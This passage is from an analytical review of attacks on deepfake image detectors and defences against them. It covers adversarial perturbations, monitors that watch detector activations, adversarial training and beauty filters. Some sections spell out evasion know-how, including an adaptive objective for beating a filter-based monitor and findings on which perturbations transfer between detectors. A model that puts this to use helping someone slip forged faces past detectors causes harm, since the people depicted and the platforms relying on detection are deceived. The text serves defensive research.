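| Five others, which the team used to check transfer | 89.1% to 100% |
| The organisers' detectors | 90.2% |
| Other teams' detectors | 57.6% |

One of the five transfer checks may not have been entirely independent. Kim and colleagues list the detector UCF among those they held back, but they also mention a second round of optimisation that recovered images for it.

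They suggest that the organisers' detectors were probably similar in design to their twelve targets, and the other teams' detectors less similar. But the detectors' thresholds for calling an image fake may also explain part of the gap. In ImageCLEF's results, three of the teams' 22 detectors correctly classified fewer than 20% of the organisers' real images. A detector that flags almost every image as fake will catch most perturbed fakes without resisting the attack. Another entry labelled nearly every image real and caught less than 6% of the teams' fakes.

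It is also hard to tell how much the perturbation contributed to the 57.6%, because the contest didn't score the same images without it. The 22 detectors missed an average of 41% of the teams' fakes, and two other teams had evasion rates of 56.6% and 56.0% against the same group of detectors.

The evidence is clearer for one of the twelve targets, a detector that combines two general image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2. Only 8% of the fakes evaded it with ordinary image processing, but 96.9% did after the team switched to PGD.

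Kim and colleagues calculated each perturbation for the whole picture, and it became less effective when a detector cropped the face first. They give no figures for this drop, but report that it varied a lot between detectors. They couldn't find a perturbation within the two-step limit that worked on both the whole picture and the cropped face, and they call evading detectors that crop "structurally infeasible".

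That is too strong as a general claim, because Hussain and colleagues succeeded with even smaller changes by computing them for the cropped face. The difficulty seems to be making one small perturbation work for both views and many detectors at once.

### Whether several detectors are harder to fool than one

An attacker who faces several detectors has to fool all of them, because the defender needs only one to flag the fake. The same three researchers, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), make this argument about voices in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*. They scored 0.95 for detecting fake voices but 0.43 for making them, though their fakes won that part of the contest. They take the gap as a sign that the defender has a structural advantage.

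However, the two scores measure different things. The score for fake voices is the evasion rate multiplied by sound quality. The team's evasion rates were 61.4% against other teams' detectors and 56.2% against the organisers'. The team's own detector also averaged the scores of four networks, so one network classifying a recording as fake was not necessarily enough to flag it.

The attack on images shows that the advantage can be small against an attacker with full access. The twelve target detectors made 289 correct detections in total, some possibly of the same fake, so at least 713 of the 1,002 images (71%) fooled all twelve.

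Flagging an image whenever any one detector scores it as likely fake also causes false alarms. The team's entry for detecting fake images used two detectors and flagged an image if either gave it a high score, or if both gave it even a slightly raised one. It caught 99.4% of the organisers' fakes and 88.2% of those that teams had made, though it also compared every image with stored fingerprints of the team's own fakes. But it correctly classified only 43.2% and 57.3% of the real images in the contest's two collections.

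Kim and colleagues attribute much of this failure to how they chose the rule about slightly raised scores. On their tuning images, the rule caught 825 more fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more real images, which looked worthwhile only because there were 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images. As proportions, the rule caught an extra 16.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged an extra 19.6% of the real images.

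### Disagreement among detectors

The team then tried to flag the perturbations with three monitors. These leave the detector unchanged, whereas adversarial training would retrain it to withstand perturbed images. Because all three monitor deepfake detectors rather than face recognition networks, they provide only indirect evidence about systems such as FakeSpotter and AmI.

Cropping had restored some detectors' verdicts much more than others', so the first monitor tested whether the pattern of these changes across detectors could reveal a perturbed image. Kim and colleagues cropped each image in three ways and recorded how much each crop changed the scores of eight detectors, which gave 24 numbers per image. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to separate perturbed fakes from unperturbed ones.

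The best of the 24 numbers had an AUC of 0.761 by itself, and some had AUCs below 0.5. The forest reached an AUC of 0.981 by combining them, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unperturbed fakes.

The team separately tested whether ordinary processing could trigger the monitor, which this pilot hadn't covered. They applied noise, blur, rotation and JPEG compression to 20 real images and compared the resulting 24 numbers with the typical pattern for perturbed fakes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The similarity was 0.92 to 0.96 for compressed images and 0.64 to 0.89 for the rest.

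Kim and colleagues also ran the monitor on the contest's test images. They didn't know how heavily each image had been compressed, so they used visible block edges to estimate its JPEG quality, which falls as compression increases.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | Share flagged as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
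| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

These groups contain 6,002 images, about a quarter of the test set, and the monitor flagged about 27% of them. Kim and colleagues count every flag as a false positive, but they don't explain how they selected the images or how they knew that none had an adversarial perturbation, so the exact error rates are uncertain. These gaps are less likely to account for the steep rise in the flag rate with compression, especially since compressing real images had produced the same pattern.

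Compression and this attack may look alike partly because the team simulated JPEG compression while computing its perturbations, which could have given the perturbations a similar structure. But Carlini and Farid's average perturbation also lined up with JPEG's blocks, although they hadn't simulated compression. Repeating the test with perturbations computed without the simulation would help show whether it contributes to the resemblance.

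Training the forest on compressed images might also help. In a separate test, a forest distinguished 400 perturbed images from 400 compressed ones with an AUC of 0.952. But the perturbed images were all generated faces and the compressed ones were all real, so the forest might have learned to tell fake faces from real ones instead.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kim and colleagues next looked at the activations inside a single detector. They expected a perturbed image to produce an unusual combination of activations, and a compressed photograph to produce a fairly normal one. They measured how unusual a combination was by its Mahalanobis distance from the average, which accounts for how much each neuron normally varies and which neurons tend to vary together.

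With two neurons, the calculation starts by expressing each activation as a number of standard deviations above its average, a for the first neuron and b for the second. If r is the correlation between the neurons, then

distance = √((a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)).

Suppose the first neuron's activation has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second's has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together.

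| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | a | b | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Q | 12 | 40 | 1 | −1 | 3.16 |

In both images, each activation is one standard deviation from its average. Image Q is three times as far away because its first activation is high while its second is low, which rarely happens. For a whole layer, the calculation uses the correlation between every pair of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs, so estimating them all reliably takes many images.

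Kim and colleagues calculated one set of averages and correlations for real images and another for fakes, then scored each new image by its distance from the nearer average. They began with the last layer before the output. In the SigLIP and DINOv2 detector, this distance separated perturbed images from all others with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing (0.5). In ForAda, a detector of manipulated faces, the AUC was 0.427.

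Compression was again the main problem. When the team compared perturbed images only with real ones compressed at quality 80, the AUCs fell to 0.182 and 0.072, because the compressed photographs were usually further from normal than the perturbed fakes. Reversing the rule, so that a small distance counted as suspicious, would separate these two groups but still leave the overall AUC close to 0.5.

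### Five layers, and a perfect score that didn't last

The team suspected that compression mainly disturbs a network's early layers, while an attack disturbs the later ones. They therefore measured the distance at five layers of DINOv2 and trained a linear classifier on the five distances. The pilot used 100 images each of real faces, unperturbed fakes, compressed real faces and perturbed fakes. The classifier separated the perturbed fakes from each of the other groups with an AUC of 1.000.

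The results for single layers don't fit the team's explanation very well. The AUC for telling perturbed images from compressed ones was 0.463 at layer 4, 1.000 at layer 9, 0.193 at layer 14 and 1.000 at layer 19, but it should have risen steadily if the explanation were right. The comparison also had the same flaw as the forest's test on compressed images, because the compressed images showed real faces and the perturbed ones showed fakes.

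On the full test set, the monitor detected nothing. It also missed all 1,002 of the team's own perturbed images, although its AUC was still 1.000 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

Kim and colleagues blame a change in the scale of the distances. They had recalculated the averages and correlations using the contest images as well as the pilot ones, and the mean distance rose from 224 to 1,514. The classifier's boundary was still based on the smaller distances.

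For example, suppose unperturbed images have distances of about 200 and perturbed ones about 250, and an alarm flags everything above 225. If every distance then becomes 6.75 times as large, the two groups move to about 1,350 and 1,690. The order of the distances is unchanged, so the AUC is too, but the alarm now flags every image. The team's classifier combined five distances and could instead flag nothing, if it had learned to treat a large distance at some layers as a sign of an unperturbed image.

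But the diagnosis does not fully explain why the distances grew. Kim and colleagues say the larger collection was more varied, but greater variation makes distances smaller in the formula. If both standard deviations in the example above doubled, images P and Q would be half as far from the average.

A change of scale should also be fairly easy to correct. The team tried five remedies, including rescaling the features and using the ratio between an image's distances from the two averages, which stays the same if both distances grow by the same factor. None detected more than 4.4% of the team's own perturbed images. This suggests that the groups also differed less than they appeared to in the pilot, which had 100 images per group, a small number for estimating so many correlations.

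### Filtering an image and watching the score

The last monitor needs no averages from other images. It slightly smooths the image and checks how much the detector's score changes. The smoothing is a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so the filter may remove much of its effect and cause the score to jump, while the score of an ordinary image should change little. If T is the filter and f the detector's score, the monitor calculates

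change = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|.

Feature squeezing, the earlier method that Tao and colleagues compared with AmI, works on the same principle.

In a first pilot, this worked well when the team monitored the detector the attack targeted. The AUC was 0.997 for images the team had perturbed to fool the SigLIP and DINOv2 detector. It was 0.384 when the team filtered the same images and monitored GenD-DINOv3, a detector of manipulated faces. Adding compressed photographs reduced the two detectors' combined AUC to 0.530.

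The team later found that it had missed much of the change by measuring probabilities instead of raw scores. A detector usually converts its raw score to a probability, and raw scores of −50 and −20 both become almost exactly 0. For one detector, filtering moved the raw score by an average of 31.06 for perturbed images and 0.85 for real ones. The average change in probability for perturbed images was only 0.30.

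Kim and colleagues therefore used raw scores to compare six detectors, all built on CLIP, a general network that learned from images and their captions. The attacked images were the team's contest entry and three further groups that it had perturbed to fool other detectors. The table gives the AUCs for the two best detectors, EFFORT and a linear probe. EFFORT adapts CLIP through a mathematical decomposition of its weights, while the linear probe leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output.

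| Attacked images | EFFORT, uncompressed | EFFORT, after JPEG at quality 80 | Linear probe, uncompressed | Linear probe, after JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entry | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Other generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The other four detectors had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.78 on uncompressed images. EFFORT's AUC of 0.98 is for images the team computed partly to fool it, since it was one of the twelve targets. The results for the other groups are probably a better guide to how EFFORT would perform against someone else's attack, as Kim and colleagues accept.

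The monitor worked best on EFFORT, which alters CLIP heavily, although the team had expected it to work best on the detectors that change CLIP the least. As expected, it worked better on the linear probe than on two other detectors that the team had trained on the same data. But it worked worse on the detector that changed about 1% of CLIP's parameters than on the one that changed nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that EFFORT may react strongly along the same directions that attacks use, but they haven't tested this. Without an explanation, an operator can't predict whether the monitor would work on a new detector.

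### The limit set by compression

The monitor works only on lightly compressed images. With EFFORT, the AUC for face swaps was 0.85 at JPEG quality 95, 0.69 at 80 and 0.47 at 70. At quality 70 and below, the team found no usable signal in any group of images, even after combining several filters.

Combining filters did help at JPEG quality 80, raising the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88 for the contest entry and from 0.68 to 0.74 for face swaps. The combination relied mainly on the 3-by-3 filter for uncompressed images and on a 5-by-5 filter for compressed images. Compression has already removed some of the finest detail, so the smaller filter has less to remove.

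An earlier version of the monitor used GenD-DINOv3's score and also recorded how three filters changed the activations of one of its inner layers. In a small pilot, it separated perturbed images from compressed ones with an AUC of 0.998. This suggests activations can help distinguish an attack from compression, but the classifier would need retraining for each detector and each new collection of images.

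An attacker might be able to avoid the filter test by saving the image at quality 70, though the perturbation would also have to survive the compression. The team computed its perturbations to survive quality 80, but doesn't report how many still fooled the detectors at 70. Since platforms often compress pictures, the monitor could also fail without any effort by the attacker.

Kim and colleagues consider the filter test attractive as a first check because it doesn't depend on statistics from a particular collection of images. An operator would still have to choose a threshold for the change in score, and compression affects that change. The disagreement monitor and the five-layer monitor both looked excellent until the team ran them on the full contest set. The team doesn't report running the filter test on that set.

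### An attacker who knows about the filter

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to evade the monitors. Even without such an attack, the disagreement monitor and the single-layer distance had trouble with ordinary compression. The filter test most needs to be tried against an adaptive attack, because it gave the best results across different groups of images.

To evade it, an attacker would look for a perturbation that gives the fake a low score both with and without the filter:

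minimise f(x + d) + f(T(x + d)), with no pixel value changed by more than e.

If both scores are about equally low, filtering changes little and the monitor has nothing to detect. The filter wouldn't block the gradient either, because it passes on one of the nine pixel values unchanged. The attacker would average over two versions of the image, much as the team had already averaged over resizing and compression.

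Every image in the contest entry fooled EFFORT, but the filter test still had an AUC of 0.98 on them, so fooling EFFORT is not enough to evade the test. The filter removes isolated changes to single pixels, so a perturbation that survives it would probably have to be smoother and might have to be larger. Kim and colleagues concede that an attack designed around EFFORT could plausibly defeat both the detector and the monitor, but they didn't try one, so it isn't known whether a change of two steps per pixel value would be enough.

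## Adversarial training and what it protects against

Adversarial training, the main alternative to a separate monitor, changes the deepfake detector itself. The developer perturbs some of the training images, keeps their correct labels and trains the detector on them, so that it learns to classify a fake as fake even after someone has altered it to look real.

Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a min-max problem. If p stands for the detector's parameters and y for an image's correct label, the developer solves this problem:

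choose p to minimise the average, over the training images x, of the largest error(p, x + d, y) that any allowed d can cause.

In adversarial training, the developer chooses the detector's parameters to minimise the largest error an attacker can cause with a perturbation d that changes no pixel value by more than e. This is the same error that ordinary training reduces, and it grows as the detector's score moves away from the correct label. Nobody can find the largest error exactly for a deep network, so the developer approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and then updates the parameters. The developer repeats the attack after each update because a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

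This makes training slow. An ordinary training step computes one gradient per image, and ten steps of PGD add ten more, so training takes about eleven times as long. *RAID* reports that retraining a detector in the ordinary way took up to 18 hours on four processors, which would become about eight days. A developer can save time by computing the perturbations once, before training starts, but the detector then never trains on attacks against its current parameters.

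Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a detector can rely on one of two clues. The first gives the right answer for 98% of unaltered images, but an attacker can always reverse it within the budget. The second is right for only 90%, and an attacker can reverse it for another 10%, so it still works for 80% of images under attack. Ordinary training favours the first clue, while adversarial training favours the second, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images by eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues saw a drop of about this size on small photographs, from about 95% to 87%.

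### The DUMB benchmark

Attackers often can't access the detector they want to fool, so *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tests adversarial training when attacker and defender share only part of their setup. It uses DUMB, an existing framework named after three parts of that setup: the source of the dataset, the model architecture, and the balance between classes, here real and fake. The paper keeps the balance fixed and varies whether the other two match, which gives four cases.

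The experiments used five detectors trained on FaceForensics++. Xception, UCF and RECCE analyse pixels, while SPSL and SRM also use frequencies. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA. FPBA was designed to fool detectors of AI-generated images and alters both pixels and frequencies. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 9 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Serrano and colleagues then retrained each detector from scratch on a mixture of 80% unaltered and 20% perturbed images. They compared eleven versions of this training, which used one, two or all three attacks. Some versions used perturbations computed only on a detector of the same design, and others used perturbations computed on detectors of several designs.

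Adversarial training barely reduced the detectors' performance on unaltered images. The average AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 before adversarial training and between 0.943 and 0.955 afterwards. On Celeb-DF v2, which none of the detectors had trained on, it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. The detectors may have avoided the usual loss in performance because only a small share of the training images were perturbed.

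The next table gives the average percentage of perturbed FaceForensics++ images that the five detectors misclassified. The attacker computed each perturbation on a detector of the same design as the target.

| Attack used in training | Tested with PGD | Tested with FGSM | Tested with FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
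| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Training on an attack made the detectors almost immune to that attack and partly protected them against the others. When Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two attacks and tested them with the third, between 29.7% and 35.7% of the adversarial images still fooled them.

These results suggest that the detectors learned to recognise particular perturbations more than to resist small changes in general. Detectors trained on PGD misclassified 31.1% of FGSM images, even though FGSM is normally weaker than PGD and had the same budget here. A detector that had solved the min-max problem with PGD should withstand both attacks.

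The 0.1% error rate is also suspiciously low. An AUC of 0.955 on unaltered images means that the false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 4.5% at any threshold, so their average is at least about 2.3%. If the attacks covered real and fake images equally, the detectors did better on perturbed images than on unaltered ones. They may have used the perturbation itself to tell real from fake, because a pattern that makes fakes look real differs from one that makes real photographs look fake. Serrano and colleagues don't test this explanation.

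### Where the training helped and where it hurt

The protection depended heavily on what the attacker and defender shared. This table gives error rates averaged over all three attacks. "Same design" and "other design" indicate whether the detector on which the attacker computed the perturbation had the same design as the target.

| Perturbed images used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other design |
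|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, same design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, same design | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA, several designs | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three, same design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

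On FaceForensics++, every version helped, and perturbations from several designs helped most against an attacker who used another design. (Serrano and colleagues write that PGD training reduced attack success from 99.6% to 20.2%, but the first figure is for PGD alone and the second is an average over three attacks. The comparable starting figure is 85.7%.)

On Celeb-DF, the same training often made the detectors worse. FGSM training raised the error rate by about 13 percentage points when the designs matched, and no version of the training reduced it by more than 7 points in either case. In all six tests that used an attack left out of training, the adversarially trained detectors made more errors than the original ones. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the perturbations they were trained on.

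The Celeb-DF results are hard to interpret, however. Serrano and colleagues present them as attacks by someone whose data differs from the defender's. But they say they computed all test perturbations on detectors trained on FaceForensics++, the defender's own dataset, and only the images came from Celeb-DF. If so, the "same design" attack on an original detector was computed on that very detector, and PGD should have succeeded nearly every time. It succeeded on only 65.1% of images, and they don't explain why.

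The error rates also include images that a detector would have misclassified without an attack, so the 53.0% and 55.8% don't measure the effect of the perturbations alone. This matters more on Celeb-DF, where the original detectors had an AUC of only about 0.80. The increases after training are still a warning, because the comparison uses the same test images before and after.

A more serious limitation of the good results on FaceForensics++ is that Serrano and colleagues computed the test perturbations on the original detectors, before adversarial training. They call the "same design" case white-box, but an attacker with full access to a retrained detector would compute new perturbations on it. The 1.1% error rate was therefore measured against an attacker whose copy of the detector is out of date. Mądry and colleagues did attack their adversarially trained network directly, and its accuracy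 on small photographs was only 46%.

### Perturbations from unfamiliar detectors

Developers can also test a detector on perturbations they did not choose. *RAID* provides 216,000 perturbed images, made from 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 fakes from four image generators. Each of three attacks perturbs every image at budgets of 8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255. The perturbations are designed to fool seven detectors at once.

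They first tested how well perturbations transferred between the seven detectors. At 16 steps, perturbations computed on one detector built on CLIP lowered the AUC of the other CLIP detectors by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUC of two detectors with a conventional design by at most 5.5%. When the attack targeted six detectors together, the AUC of the seventh always fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise within the same limits lowered AUC by an average of 10% to 16% across the seven detectors, compared with 65% to 87% for the computed perturbations.

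The attack on six detectors had an advantage, since the six often included a close relative of the seventh. The finished collection had weaker and less even effects on nine detectors from outside the group:

| Detector | AUC on unaltered images | AUC on images perturbed by up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple classifiers trained by *RAID*'s creators | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
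| EFFORT | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| D3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |

As *RAID* emphasises, doing badly on these images is strong evidence that a detector isn't robust, but doing well is much weaker evidence that it is. EFFORT's AUC, for example, fell by only 0.14 on them, but in the ImageCLEF contest every image in Kim and colleagues' entry fooled it, with changes of at most 2 steps. Kim and colleagues had full access to EFFORT, whereas the attack behind *RAID* never used it.

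Two recent attacks were designed to improve transfer, and both were tested on the same 1,403 fake images from a 2025 contest. *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to fool detectors whose parameters the attacker can't see, while keeping the changes hard to notice. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 detector with 99.6% of the images and a DenseNet-121 detector with 98.8%. But the changes were often substantial, and the altered images' similarity to the originals averaged 69 on a scale where 100 means identical.

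Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MIG-COW*, aimed to find perturbations that work on detectors with very different designs. Their attack succeeded 99.96% of the time on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 detectors to which they had full access, but only 7.16% of the time on average on two unfamiliar detectors. The success rate was 3.50% on a vision transformer, which compares all parts of an image with each other, and 10.83% on a DenseNet-121 that analysed frequencies.

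The large gap between the two attacks on unfamiliar detectors doesn't mean that the first is fourteen times better, because Ho and colleagues computed perturbations on detectors similar to the target and used the target's classifications to help choose the final images. They didn't test a transformer or a detector that analyses frequencies. Neither team tried its attack on an adversarially trained detector.

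Seo and colleagues also found that a matching design isn't enough for an attack to transfer. They added a third source detector with the same transformer design as one of the unfamiliar targets, but this detector recognised only about 70% of the unaltered fakes. The success rate against that target fell from 3.50% to 1.50%. Secrecy may therefore protect a detector quite well if its design and training are unusual, but a platform can't be sure that no attacker has a similar detector.

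### Improving a detector without adversarial training

Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, avoid adversarial training because suitable perturbed images are often scarce and an attacker can use an adversarially trained detector to compute new ones. They instead try to make detectors rely on clues that current attacks don't target.

Shahjahan and colleagues mainly study an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024. The attack adjusts an image generator instead of adding noise to a finished picture. The adjusted generator produces images that match a description, such as "a smiling face", and also fool a substitute detector. Shahjahan's team tested seven recent detectors on faces made this way. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%, with D3 the highest.

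D3 already received a second copy of each image, cut into shuffled patches so that the detector can't rely only on the arrangement of the scene. Shahjahan and colleagues also rotate the patches at random, although this brought no gain in their tests. Their version also uses the noise that a program separates from the picture's content, and a set of statistics that includes kurtosis, which is high when a list of numbers has unusually many extreme values. They expect the spikes that GANs leave among an image's frequencies to remain when an attacker changes a facial expression.

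The changes raised D3's accuracy from 81.9% to 97.15%. Part of the improvement may have come from new training data. Shahjahan and colleagues trained their version partly on unattacked faces from the same source as the test images, but used the published version of D3 as the baseline. Kurtosis still seems to have mattered, because the modified detector was at most 85.3% accurate without it.

They also modified five weaker detectors, and all five improved. In the most extreme case, the attack had reduced a frequency-based detector's detection rate for fakes by 88.35%, and the modification cut this loss to 9.8%. Another detector improved less, with its largest loss falling from 72.76% to 58.60%.

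These results don't show that the detectors can resist pixel perturbations. On *RAID*, the modified D3's average precision (a summary of precision across thresholds) rose only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.8725. Shahjahan and colleagues consider such attacks a lesser threat because they tend to degrade image quality. *RAID* likewise reports that changes of 16 and 32 steps clearly alter an image's structure, but attackers with full access have succeeded with much smaller changes.

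An attacker can also target the new statistics. In a preliminary test, Shahjahan and colleagues adjusted fakes so that their kurtosis matched that of real photographs. The improved frequency-based detector then caught about 30% fewer fakes, even though kurtosis was among its inputs. They say the result needs further experiments, but it suggests that this defence also weakens once an attacker knows about it.

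### Beauty filters

People routinely use software to smooth skin and sharpen features before they post a picture. *Realism to Deception* (Saeed, Ul Haq and Malik, 2025) tests whether such tools also hide deepfakes from detectors. It covers two simple smoothing filters, a frequency filter that removes fine detail, a skin-smoothing method called FabSoften, and GFPGAN, which uses an image generator to restore a face. It also tests FabSoften and GFPGAN together. None of these tools uses the detector's parameters or scores.

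Saeed and colleagues applied the enhancement tools to three collections of fake videos and tested six detectors. On FaceForensics++, 36% to 42% of fakes passed as real after the simplest blur, and 71% to 77% after the combination. The highest rate in any test was 87.39%. Saeed and colleagues don't report how many fakes passed without enhancement at the same threshold, so these figures overstate the tools' effect by an unknown amount.

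The tools blurred away fine detail, and GFPGAN also changed some faces drastically, including their apparent age and symmetry. A forger who needs an exact likeness might therefore be unable to use it. For other purposes, the changes could make a fake more convincing to people and help it evade the detector.

Training on small perturbations may not protect against beauty filters. The min-max problem covers only changes within the chosen budget, whereas a beauty filter has no such limit and can replace a whole region of skin. Saeed and colleagues didn't test a detector trained on calculated perturbations, but they did retrain Xception on enhanced images. The table gives its AUC on FaceForensics++.

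| Enhancement used in training | Tested on edge-preserving smoothing | Tested on FabSoften | Tested on FabSoften with GFPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Edge-preserving smoothing | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| FabSoften | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| FabSoften with GFPGAN | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

As in the DUMB benchmark, the detector did best on what it had been trained on. Training on the strongest enhancement also helped with the weaker ones, but training on a weaker one hardly helped with the strongest. A developer would therefore have to anticipate which tools people will use.

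The developer would also need many enhanced photographs of real people. Otherwise, the detector could learn to treat smooth skin as a sign of a fake and flag many ordinary users. Saeed and colleagues don't make clear whether they enhanced the real faces too, so their AUCs may not show how often this would happen.

### Adversarial training or activation monitoring

None of these studies compares adversarial training with activation monitoring under the same attack, and their published figures can't replace such a comparison because the tests differed. Serrano and colleagues measured errors on perturbations computed before the detectors were retrained, while the strongest attacks on activation monitors were designed with full knowledge of the monitor and mostly targeted object classifiers.

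A fair comparison of adversarial training and monitoring would use two copies of the same deepfake detector, one retrained on adversarial examples and the other given a monitor. Both systems would need the same false positive rate on unaltered photographs, since a monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more images. The attacker would have the same budget and full access to each finished system, and would compute new perturbations using the retrained detector's parameters, but would have to fool both the detector and the monitor in the other system.

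A developer could also combine adversarial training with monitoring. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* already does this by training a monitor on images optimised to evade it. FakeSpotter's small classifier could similarly be trained on the neuron counts of perturbed fakes, without changing the face recognition network. But if the perturbations came only from attacks on other detectors, the classifier might learn to recognise those attacks and still miss fakes perturbed to evade FakeSpotter itself.
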